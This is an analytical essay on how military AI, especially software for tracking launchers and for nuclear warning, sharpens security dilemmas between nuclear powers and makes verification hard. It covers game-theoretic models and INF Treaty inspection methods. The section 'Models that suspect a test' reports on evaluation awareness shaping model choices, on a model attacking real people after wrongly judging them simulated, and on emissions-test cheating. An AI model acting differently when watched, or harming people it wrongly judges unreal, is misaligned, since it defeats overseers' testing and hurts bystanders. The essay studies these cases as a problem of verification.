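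| Defence | Yes | Submarines that the rival cannot find | Warning; tracking in the open ocean today |

The most dangerous situation is one in which states that only want safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and both sides gain by firing first in a crisis. It is less dangerous when a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

Jervis calls warning systems purely defensive because they don't make a first strike easier, so warning software belongs in the bottom row as long as it is used only for warning. If the same satellites and programs also search for launchers, an outsider can no longer tell the two uses apart.

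Tracking software for land targets is ambiguous because a program that recognises missile launchers can also recognise tanks and supply trucks. By the earlier calculations, the defender still has the advantage, since A needs at least three distant weapons per launcher even with perfect software. But if B's planners also assume the worst about A's weapons and guidance, they will behave as if they were in the top row.

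The uses are easier to tell apart at sea. Jervis thought a navy could protect shipping without threatening the other side's missile submarines, though this would be difficult. He also saw that a peaceful state might not try, because it knows it would not exploit a safe position and so is likely to believe that its submarine hunting doesn't frighten anyone.

Software that passes orders faster helps a state retaliate, but it also helps the state coordinate a first strike. The Soviet Perimeter system, by contrast, was useless for starting a war because it responded only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, though this could reassure only outsiders who knew that rule.

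### A system built against somebody else

A state may alarm a rival it did not have in mind. In an example from Geist and Lohn's RAND paper, the United States develops a system to find the mobile launchers of a small nuclear power, and Russia and China see it as a threat to their own launchers.

Russia and China would have good reason to worry about a satellite constellation built to find North Korean missile launchers. Satellites in low orbit circle the whole planet, so a constellation that passes over North Korea every few minutes also passes over much of Russia and China. Software trained to recognise one country's launchers could also help its owner learn to recognise another's. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, so a system that was barely good enough for North Korea would do poorly there. But the United States could add satellites, and Chinese analysts would plan for that.

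Using short-range drones based near the small state could make the purpose clearer, because they can't search Siberia. But drones are easier to shoot down, so the American military might prefer the satellites for reasons unrelated to Russia or China.

### A two-player game

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to arm without seeing the other's choice. A arms by building the tracker, and B arms by buying the larger force.

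| | A restrains | A arms |
|---|---|---|
| B restrains | 4 each | B gets 0, A gets 3 |
| B arms | B gets 3, A gets 0 | 2 each |

A and B both do best if both restrain. Let p be the probability B assigns to A restraining. Restraint is worth 4p to B on average, while arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice for B only if p is more than two-thirds.

Governments can also miss the best outcome by failing to consider it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case where neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

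Now suppose A's AI might make a disarming strike succeed, so that being caught unarmed costs B 6 instead of yielding 0. Restraint is then worth 4p − 6(1 − p), and it pays only if p is at least eight-ninths. For any cost c, the threshold is

p ≥ (2 + c) / (3 + c)

The figure of 6 could be an average. If there is a 10 percent chance that the software works, and B would lose 60 in that case and nothing otherwise, B's expected loss is 6. A planner who assumes that the software works would use 60 instead and would need to be 98 percent sure of A's restraint, a level of confidence that hardly any government has in a rival.

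Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can safely wait doesn't have to guess p. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions before reacting. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. A good tracker would make B's position less like Britain's and more like Austria's, and a software update would be harder for B to notice than an army.

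### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The probability p is not fixed, since A's choice depends on what A expects of B. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such expectations could turn a small fear into a large one. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think the other is about to, or that the other expects him to.

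Schelling found that perfectly rational players would not frighten each other into a war in this way. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack a value of 0. A successful surprise attack was worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. He gave each side a known probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or by mistake. Waiting is better as long as the other side's P is below 1 − h. With h at 0.5, both sides wait if P is 20 percent and both attack if it is 80 percent. If the known risks don't justify an attack by themselves, fearing that the other side is afraid doesn't give either side a reason to attack.

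A better tracker makes a surprise attack more valuable. If it raises h from 0.5 to 0.9, the highest risk a rational rival will tolerate falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. So AI could make a crisis more dangerous even without making either government more reckless.

The multiplier returns when Schelling adds imperfect warning systems. A state that becomes more afraid of an attack makes its warning system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will launch on a false alarm. Its rival sees a greater danger and does the same. Suppose each state adds half a percentage point to its own risk of a mistaken attack for every point the other adds. An initial rise of one point in one state's risk then grows to a combined rise of two points. If each adds 0.9 points instead, the combined rise is ten points, and if each adds a full point, the risks keep rising.

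Both states would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that they would struggle to enforce such an agreement. Sensitivity depends partly on how much proof a government will wait for before acting, which outsiders cannot see. In a machine-learning system, that threshold might be a single number that an operator could change in seconds.

Nobody has measured how strongly real governments react, so we can't use the model to determine whether the multiplier is closer to two or ten. The model does show that the danger depends on both sides reacting, because the process stops if either state refuses to make its warning system more sensitive.

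### Costly signals

B can also learn about A's motives by watching what A is willing to risk. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He calls a signal costly if a hostile state would lose too much by faking it.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes a two-round version of Kydd's model, in which the states deal with a smaller issue before the main one. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from cheating a partner who cooperates. For a hostile state, these values are reversed. Either kind of state loses 1 if it cooperates and the other state cheats, and gets nothing if both cheat.

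Suppose each state thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. Neither will cooperate on the main issue straight away, because the payoffs justify doing so only if that chance is at least 50 percent. But a benign state will risk a first deal worth up to 67 percent as much as the main issue. A hostile state will cheat immediately if the first deal is worth more than 40 percent as much; otherwise it will be tempted to behave well and cheat later. A first deal between 40 and 67 percent therefore shows each state which kind the other is. If each thinks the chance that the other is benign is only 10 percent, the range is 20 to 25 percent.

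AI could make this range much narrower. Suppose a side that cooperates with a cheat loses 4 instead of 1, because the cheat might gain the ability to disarm it. With trust at 20 percent, the first deal has to be worth about 12 to 13 percent of the main one. No diplomat could set a deal's value that precisely. The model also assumes that each side can see whether the other kept the first deal.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory. Intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd had predicted, but the effect was much smaller than expected. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, and pairs of benign players still often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust made success less likely, although in theory the players could have succeeded by starting with a smaller deal. Governments have more information and much more to lose than laboratory subjects, but the experiment still suggests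 that signals can weaken a spiral without reliably ending it.

### When the rival wants more than safety

All of this matters less if A wants to expand. Offensive realists, who share the neorealist view that states must prepare for the worst, argue that reassurance is difficult because a gesture that leaves a state exposed is too dangerous for a frightened government to make, and a safe one proves little, since an aggressor would make it too.

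In the two-player game, suppose A is greedy and gets 5 from arming alone instead of 3. A then prefers to arm whatever B does, and wins easily if B restrains itself. Even if B is certain that a peaceful A would show restraint, B should arm if it sees more than a one in three chance that A is greedy. If B loses 6 when caught unarmed, more than a one in nine chance is enough. AI increases this loss, so smaller doubts about A's motives are enough to justify arming.

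Sometimes the hostile reading is correct. In January 1939, Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler's arms programme was defensive. Chamberlain replied that no combination of powers could successfully attack Germany any more, and asked why it wanted more weapons. An adviser who saw every build-up as a misunderstanding would have advised him badly.

As a general rule, though, assuming the worst is flawed because, as Yoder and Haynes point out, rational governments can't ignore credible evidence about each other's intentions. Jervis adds that a state whose arsenal looks excessive may be insecure, in which case it will reduce the arsenal if its rival is conciliatory and reply in kind if its rival is confrontational.

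B can avoid part of this choice by hiding its forces better and making its communications harder to disrupt, which protects it from a greedy A without giving a frightened A much new to fear. B's uncertainty about A's motives matters most when B is considering weapons that could also destroy A's forces.

### Arms races and unsafe systems

Governments could react dangerously to each other's AI without spending much on it. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military AI did not amount to an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two comparable rivals cause each other to increase military spending at abnormal rates. Spending normally grew by 4 to 5 percent a year, but in arms races it grew by more than 10 percent and sometimes by as much as 25.

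One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 percent of the defence budget. Increasing that budget by 10 percent would have required an extra $70 billion in one year, 14 times the AI figure. The estimate is old, but military AI spending would have to be far larger to push the total budget past Wallace's threshold.

Scharre nevertheless thought that rivals faced a security dilemma. He worried that each would automate more of its operations to keep up with the other until events moved too fast for people to control. He compared this with automated trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Nobody has the authority to halt two armies the way regulators can halt a stock exchange.

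Scharre also worried that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to field AI before testing it properly. Testing was cut short in this way on the American V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows that militaries cut corners but not that a security dilemma makes them do it. Scharre also acknowledges that militaries have strong reasons to want reliable weapons.

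By 2026 the nuclear part of this competition was still limited, at least in the United States. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was using AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, but also in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Scharre and Depp saw modest progress on human control, including China's public agreement with the United States in November 2024 that people must keep control of nuclear weapons.

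This is some evidence against a spiral driven by AI in nuclear command. It is much weaker evidence against one driven by AI that tracks launchers, because software for ordinary intelligence analysis may also be able to find them. A program that the Pentagon doesn't regard as nuclear could therefore still alarm China.

Talk of a race has shifted towards more general systems. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 an American congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They see a race narrative in the United States, but say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States may be preparing to beat a competitor that is not pursuing the same goal, much as it did during the missile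 gap.

### What states reveal and what they hide

A might not boast about a tracker that worked, although B's analysts may hope it would. Revealing a secret capability can impress a rival, but it also helps the rival to counter it, as Green and Long (2019) explain in *Conceal or Reveal?*. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability that they could duplicate and that the rival might struggle to counter.

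A tracker that relies on one mistake by B's crews, such as a radio habit, fails this test. B could change the habit in a week, so A would probably keep the tracker secret. A large satellite network is easier to reveal, since B can already see it and can't do much about it.

B therefore learns little from A's silence. Suppose B's analyst thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A has an excellent tracker, and that A would hide it 80 percent of the time. If A says nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall only to about 8 percent. A boast may not resolve B's uncertainty either, because A could be bluffing.

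Naval strategist Holmes (2020), reviewing their work in *Article Review 145*, sees a less stark choice. A state can show its capabilities and keep the technical details secret. B could let A see that it has good decoys without showing how to recognise them. Holmes also warns that crews who never practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may find that it works badly, or not at all.

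Green and Long's main case is American submarine hunting in the Cold War. As Holmes recounts, early Soviet missile submarines had to approach the American coast because their missiles had a short range. When the missiles improved, the Soviet navy kept the submarines near home under the protection of ships and land-based aircraft, partly because Western submarine hunting was improving too.

The Soviet navy was responding to the threat of having its submarines tracked by making them safer, as B might do. The submarines were also farther from American shores. But an American analyst who saw only the growing fleet of ships around them could easily have taken the buildup for preparation to fight at sea.

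### Three or more nuclear powers

Other countries watch B's response too. Suppose A's tracker leads B to add 100 launchers. B's neighbour C adds 50 because of B, and C's neighbour D adds 25 because of C. A then faces 175 new launchers in three countries, even if it built the tracker against a different country. If A gives up the tracker, B may still keep its launchers because of C's new ones.

Pakistan's multiple warheads, built partly to overcome Indian missile defences that use AI, could be one link in such a chain. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that nuclear weapons are now more deeply embedded in world politics than during the Cold War, including among second- and third-tier powers. Bracken also expects technological advantages to be brief because rivals copy or counter them. If so, a state in the middle of a chain may alarm one neighbour with a new system built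 to counter another neighbour's old one.

B also needs more launchers if two rivals might attack together. In the earlier example, A had 300 missiles and needed three to destroy each launcher, so B needed 120 launchers to be sure of keeping 20. If C also has 300 missiles and equally good software, B needs 220. A will probably compare those 220 launchers with its own forces and ignore C's.

Parity is impossible if each of three powers, A, B and C, wants as many weapons as the other two combined. If A has as many as B and C together, then B can match A and C together only if C has none. Second-strike capability is an easier goal, because all three can have it at once.

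Schelling adds that two states have less reason to lower their alert if they must also guard against a third. He compares them to armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, who could agree to be slower to shoot on sight but would still have to worry about meeting a burglar. He also cites Arthur Lee Burns, an Australian scholar, on how a third state could provoke a war between two others with an attack of uncertain origin. Rendall et al. fear that advanced AI would make large-scale deception easier for third parties, which would make such a provocation more plausible.

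### Telling a spiral from a contest of aims

B's analyst can look for evidence that distinguishes a frightened rival from an ambitious one.

| Evidence | Suggests fear | Suggests wider aims |
|---|---|---|
| When A's programme began | After B's own build-up | Before B did anything alarming |
| Where A places its sensors | Around its own bases and submarines | Where B's forces hide |
| What A buys with them | Protection for its own missiles | Enough nearby weapons to hit B's whole force |
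| What A asks for | Limits on both sides | Territory or political concessions |
| What A does when B eases off | Slows down | Keeps going or speeds up |

Equipment with no innocent use deserves extra weight. Jervis notes that states worry more about a rival's new transport links when those links have no commercial value. Similarly, sensors useful only for finding missile submarines are stronger evidence of A's intentions than satellites that also track tanks.

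No single piece of evidence is likely to be decisive. Suppose B starts with even odds that A only wants safety, and assumes that such an A would show restraint. B needs odds of eight to one to reach the threshold of eight-ninths, and three independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each were twice as likely to come from a frightened state as from an ambitious one. But the evidence may not be independent, since a government that plans to deceive B could arrange several pieces of it together.

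A may also both fear B's missiles and want a disputed island, in which case reassurance might slow the build-up without settling the dispute. B would learn most from how A reacts to restraint, but B has to hold back first to find out. B can limit the risk by starting with something small and reversible, such as delaying the next ten launchers by six months.

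## Why it is hard to reassure a rival about machine learning

Suppose B delays its next ten launchers, and A wants to reciprocate. A could make a claim about capability (its software can't find B's launchers), intent (it promises not to use the software against them), or reliability (its warning and command software won't start a war by mistake). These claims help only if B believes them. People who say that AI is too opaque for such reassurance often have different obstacles in mind, and not every obstacle blocks every claim.

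### Five kinds of opacity

Satellites can't photograph software, and this mainly blocks reassurance about capability, because A can't show that it has no tracker. An image-recognition network with 100 million adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. B's inspectors could confirm the destruction of a missile by watching it burn, but if they watched A delete its tracker, they still wouldn't know whether A had other copies.

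A's own engineers may be unable to explain or predict what its software will do, which makes it hard to reassure B that the software is reliable. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that a system validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in East Asia, even if its training covered both. A could therefore be wrong, even if honest, when it promises B that its warning software would never mistake a satellite launch for an attack.

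A could offer test results instead, but ruling out a rare error takes many tests. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its owner can be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below about 3/n. In the earlier example, launch on warning reduced B's total risk only if fewer than about one in 30,000 false alarms led to a launch. To show that the rate was this low, B would need to run about 90,000 realistic false alarms without a mistake. Real false alarms come once a year in that example, so nearly all of the tests would have to be simulations.

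An update can also change the software in minutes. Even if B believes A's account of what the tracker can do today, it doesn't know what the tracker will be able to do next month, so reassurance about capability doesn't last long. A promise about intent is weaker too, because A could break it in an afternoon, even after keeping it for years. An inspector who visits every few weeks will probably notice a new missile base, but not a program that A loads for a day. A could offer to freeze the software, but then A couldn't correct faults, and B would have less reason to trust the software's reliability.

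The fourth obstacle is that one model can serve civilian, conventional and nuclear purposes, which makes it hard to reassure a rival about intent. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that military and civilian uses of foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks, are hard to tell apart at every stage from training to deployment. Computers for climate modelling can also run military simulations, and a company's customer-service model can be adapted to analyse intelligence. A Carnegie Endowment report on arms control warns of a growing "entanglement" between nuclear and non-nuclear systems within the armed forces, including command and warning systems that serve both. A might truthfully say that it bought a model for its army, but this would hardly reassure B if A's nuclear planners could use it too.

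A model's ability depends on how much computing power is used to run it. It also depends on "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task, which techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as a key factor in recent progress. Even if A gave B the model, B could not be sure how capable it was in A's hands, because B would have only its own computers and scaffolding to test it with. Extra chips matter even for a narrow program. If A's peacetime computers can check only a tenth of its satellite images, ten times as many chips would let A check them all with the same software.

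### How inspectors told an SS-20 from an SS-25

Earlier weapons had features that inspectors could measure, even when two types looked alike. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but permitted the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The Soviets planned to put SS-25s at some former SS-20 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might hide an SS-20.

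According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar but not interchangeable first stages, and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had a third stage, and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory at Votkinsk where the Soviets assembled the SS-25. They could not enter the factory, but they could weigh, measure and scan any departing railcar big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and they could look into an open canister eight times a year.

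The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how inspectors at the bases measured the fast neutrons coming out of a closed canister, because three warheads gave off a different pattern from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them on the spot. A missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The Americans could also pick one canister at random and look inside, whatever the readings.

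The tolerance could be this wide because the two missiles' neutron readings were so far apart. In the simplest case, three warheads give off three times as many neutrons as one. If an SS-25 gives a reading of 100, anything up to 150 passes, and an SS-20 at around 300 clearly fails. Inspectors could tell one warhead from three without learning how either side built them. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear components.

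Physical checks also caused disputes. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) describes one in March 1990, when a railcar carrying a missile rolled away from the American monitoring site at Votkinsk. But the treaty survived this "Votkinsk missile crisis", and by the end of May 1991 both countries had eliminated all their declared missiles.

### What the equivalent for a model would be

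The neutron reading worked because the signal depended on the number of warheads, passed through the canister wall and was hard to disguise. A model gives off no such signal of its performance, since a network that finds 30 percent of launchers may have the same structure and file size as one that finds 90 percent, and differ only in its numerical weights.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the INF Treaty, whose physical measurements trained experts could check against objective standards. They write that no comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour by AI before it happens. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a network do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods can't yet give conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.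 B's experts would be even harder to convince, since they have reason to suspect a trick.

Some simpler checks are possible, such as comparing digital fingerprints. A digital fingerprint is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and changing the file changes the code. If A's tracker gave the same code in June as in January, B would know that A had shown it the same file both times, but not what the file can do or whether A runs it in its command centre.

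B could also run the tracker on its own photographs and count the launchers it found. This comes closest to the neutron reading because it measures what B is worried about. But A would want the tracker to fail, and could hand over a weakened copy or one built to miss launchers in certain pictures. To cheat, the Soviets would have had to hide the neutrons from two extra warheads, which is much harder. Even if A handed over the real tracker and it failed, A could retrain it the following week with better pictures.

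Hickey thinks that, of a model's inputs, computing power is the most promising for separating civilian from military work. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles, and the total would limit what A could train and run. But inspectors at a data centre might learn how much computing power it had without learning what it was used for, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk could tell which missile was leaving the factory.

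### The trade-off between transparency and security

Even a perfect test would be useless if A refused to allow it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. They find this tension in three periods of arms competition that account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries.

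A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, shows how the two requirements determine whether a deal is possible. Suppose A gains 10 if it cheats without B noticing, and loses 40 if B catches it and the deal collapses. A can then expect to lose by cheating if B has more than a 20 percent chance of catching it. But closer inspection also exposes more of A's secrets. If each ten-point rise in the detection rate reduces A's security by 5, and the deal is worth 20 to A, then A will accept a rate of up to 40 percent. Any rate between 20 and 40 percent suits both sides.

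Now suppose A could gain 60 by cheating and building a tracker good enough to disarm B. B then needs a detection rate of at least 60 percent, but A still won't accept a rate above 40 percent. No deal is possible, even though both would be better off with a deal that A kept.

Coe and Vaynman's cases show what kinds of secrets governments worry about. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections.

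In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, thorough inspections would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that concealed his weapons programmes and protected his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding banned weapons, but according to Coe and Vaynman he was protecting his regime. If A refuses, for ordinary security reasons, to open its software to inspection, B could easily make the same mistake.

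The INF negotiators found a way to detect violations while revealing fewer secrets. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might study its stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round, it asked for access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. In the example above, a sensor that halved the loss of security from detection would let A accept a detection rate of up to 80 percent, making a deal at 60 percent possible.

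It is hard to say how much the sensor contributed to this success. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. A government that thinks war is less likely may also worry less about what inspectors see, so the trade-off could depend on political relations as well as technology.

For AI, the trade-off is probably worst in warning systems. If A let B study its warning software to show that false alarms were rare, B might also learn what sort of attack the software would miss. Studying software that tracks launchers would mainly show B how to hide them, since B could test camouflage on its own computers until the software failed. A would lose little by this if it really wanted B's launchers to be safe. But A may have built the tracker for use against another country, and B could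 pass on what it learned. The inspection might also show B that the tracker was better than it had feared.

### Technologies whose uses are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, build on this argument to explain which technologies states manage to control. They consider how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely, and the more widely the technology is used, the more secrets unrelated to the agreement they will expose. Technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", where states won't accept the inspections a deal would need.

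Of the 24 weapons technologies Vaynman and Volpe examined, five fell in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. States failed to agree on limits for almost all of these. The one exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems. Efforts to limit nuclear technology went better, even though a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, and states have been willing to let them in.

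A technology can become easier to control, as rockets did. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when the Soviet space programme and military used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, military missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known sites above ground. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the change in the rockets, whereas Coe and Vaynman attribute it to better spy satellites. The first explanation is more encouraging for AI, because satellites cannot observe software but states can choose to keep nuclear software separate from everything else.

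As spacecraft became better at meeting and docking, repair missions became harder to tell from attacks. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans regarded it as civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because any sign of a military purpose will probably be deep inside the software. They derive this forecast from their theory and did not test it. Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them but exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, as much of military AI does. They acknowledge that including these technologies would have seemed to strengthen their case, since no agreements limit them, but they say states had little to gain from limiting them anyway.

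The forecast also fits AI in general better than it fits a launcher tracker. A program that recognises only one type of launcher is highly specialised, and inspectors who studied it might learn little about A's other software. They would learn much more if A had built it with the same tools and images as its program for finding tanks. B would then have to tell nuclear uses from conventional ones, but Vaynman and Volpe's measure concerns the difference between military and civilian uses.

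### Models that suspect a test

General-purpose models create a further problem because they may recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor such models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

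In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from the American company Anthropic on how often awareness of a test affects the behaviour of its Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is a general-purpose model, not a known nuclear system. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings during automated audits, and a judge then scored each transcript. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for the company's Opus 5.5 model. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. B would need that information to interpret a test.

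A model can also mistake reality for a test. During a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

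Suppose A used a model like these to advise its commanders, and showed B the records of 1,000 simulated crises in which the model never recommended a launch. B could reasonably ask whether the model had treated the simulations as exercises, and whether it might treat a real crisis as an exercise and be less careful. No public evidence shows either problem in nuclear command software, but A would struggle to prove that its own software had neither.

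The owner of a narrow image-recognition program can make it behave differently during a test, even though the program has no awareness of being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. This quite ordinary code fooled regulators for years.

### Whether AI is worse than what came before

Governments lived with a good deal of opacity before machine learning.

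| System | What a rival can't see | What a rival can count |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles with several warheads | The number of warheads inside | Missiles and silos |
| Missile defence | Improvements to software and sensors | Interceptors and large radars |
| Cyber weapons | Nearly everything | Very little |
| AI for finding launchers | Its accuracy and training data | Satellites, large drones and missiles within range |
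| AI for warning and command | How it would behave in a real crisis | Computers and radars, which say little about this |

Warheads stayed hidden for a long time. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory (1971) studied how to verify multiple warheads through on-site inspection, using neutrons and gamma rays. It also considered how intrusive the inspections would be and what countermeasures were possible. The superpowers signed the INF Treaty, with its neutron readings, 16 years later. In the meantime, they limited launchers, which their satellites could count. According to Sandia Lab News, the later START and New START treaties used the same neutron equipment as the INF Treaty to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear really were. A method for inspecting models might take just as long to develop, and Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may change considerably even during one negotiation.

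Missile defence raised similar doubts. In the 1960s, American analysts argued over whether a Soviet network of anti-aircraft missiles could also stop ballistic missiles. Today, new software could improve the odds of a hit without any visible change to the interceptor. But each of the 44 American interceptors mentioned earlier carries only one device for hitting a target. Even with perfect software, they can destroy at most 44 warheads, so a rival can plan around that number without seeing the software.

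Cyber weapons resemble AI most closely. They are invisible, their owners can alter them quickly, and a state that reveals one to reassure its rival will probably lose the use of it, because the rival will fix the weakness it exploits. A system that tracks missile launchers is probably no more opaque than a cyber weapon, since it needs satellites or drones, which a rival may be able to observe.

An important difference between AI and multiple warheads is that even the owner of an AI system may not know what it would do. The Soviets knew how many warheads an SS-25 carried and could open the canister to prove it. A state could let a rival inspect its whole AI system and still be unable to show how the network would behave in a war. This problem isn't entirely new, because nobody in 1983 expected the Soviet warning system to report an American strike that didn't exist. But engineers could trace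 a fault in rules that people had written, which is much harder to do in a trained network.

B may not need to inspect a tracker's software. As the earlier calculations showed, the number of A's missiles and their flight time limit what even perfect software could achieve, unless the missiles can adjust their aim in flight. B can instead watch for new missiles or for missiles moving closer.

B can learn far less from hardware about A's warning and command systems. The same computer can run a safe program or a dangerous one, so inspectors could count every machine in A's command centre and learn nothing about the chance of a mistaken launch. The argument that it is harder to reassure a rival about AI than about earlier weapons is therefore much stronger for warning and command than for tracking.

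Even for tracking, the limits on hardware reassure B only if its planners take them into account. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that policymakers who lack better information may overestimate what military AI can do, to avoid investing too little.

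## Choosing measures to reassure a rival

A can't prove to B what its software will do, but it can reassure B in other ways. It could promise that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, keep some of its missiles away from B's launchers, or agree with B on rules for drones that meet at sea. These measures address different fears, and B gains little from one that addresses a fear it doesn't have.

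Most measures for reassuring a rival are confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that a conflict is less likely to escalate by accident. Arms control goes further, because it limits weapons and usually includes verification.

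| Measure | Fear it answers | What the rival can check | How to evade it | Cost to the state offering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | A machine will launch by itself | Almost nothing | Keep an automatic mode secret | Gives up automatic retaliation |
| Limits on nearby weapons | Launchers will be found and hit | Land bases and large vehicles | Use submarines, or move weapons in quickly | Less support for nearby allies |
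| Incidents agreement | A drone's mistake will look like an attack | How drones behave | Blame a deliberate act on the software | Less freedom to follow the rival's forces |
| Exchanges on testing | Untested software will fail in a crisis | Published procedures | Publish good procedures and ignore them | May improve the rival's weapons |
| National fail-safe review | An accident or unauthorised launch | That a review took place | Shelve the findings | Time, money and embarrassment |
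| Checks on computing hardware | The rival's AI will leap ahead | Chips at declared sites | Hide some chips elsewhere | Exposes commercial and military secrets |
| Shared decision aid | Software will advise leaders to strike | How the shared copy responds | Use a different version | Shows the rival how to manipulate the advice |

### Pledges of human control

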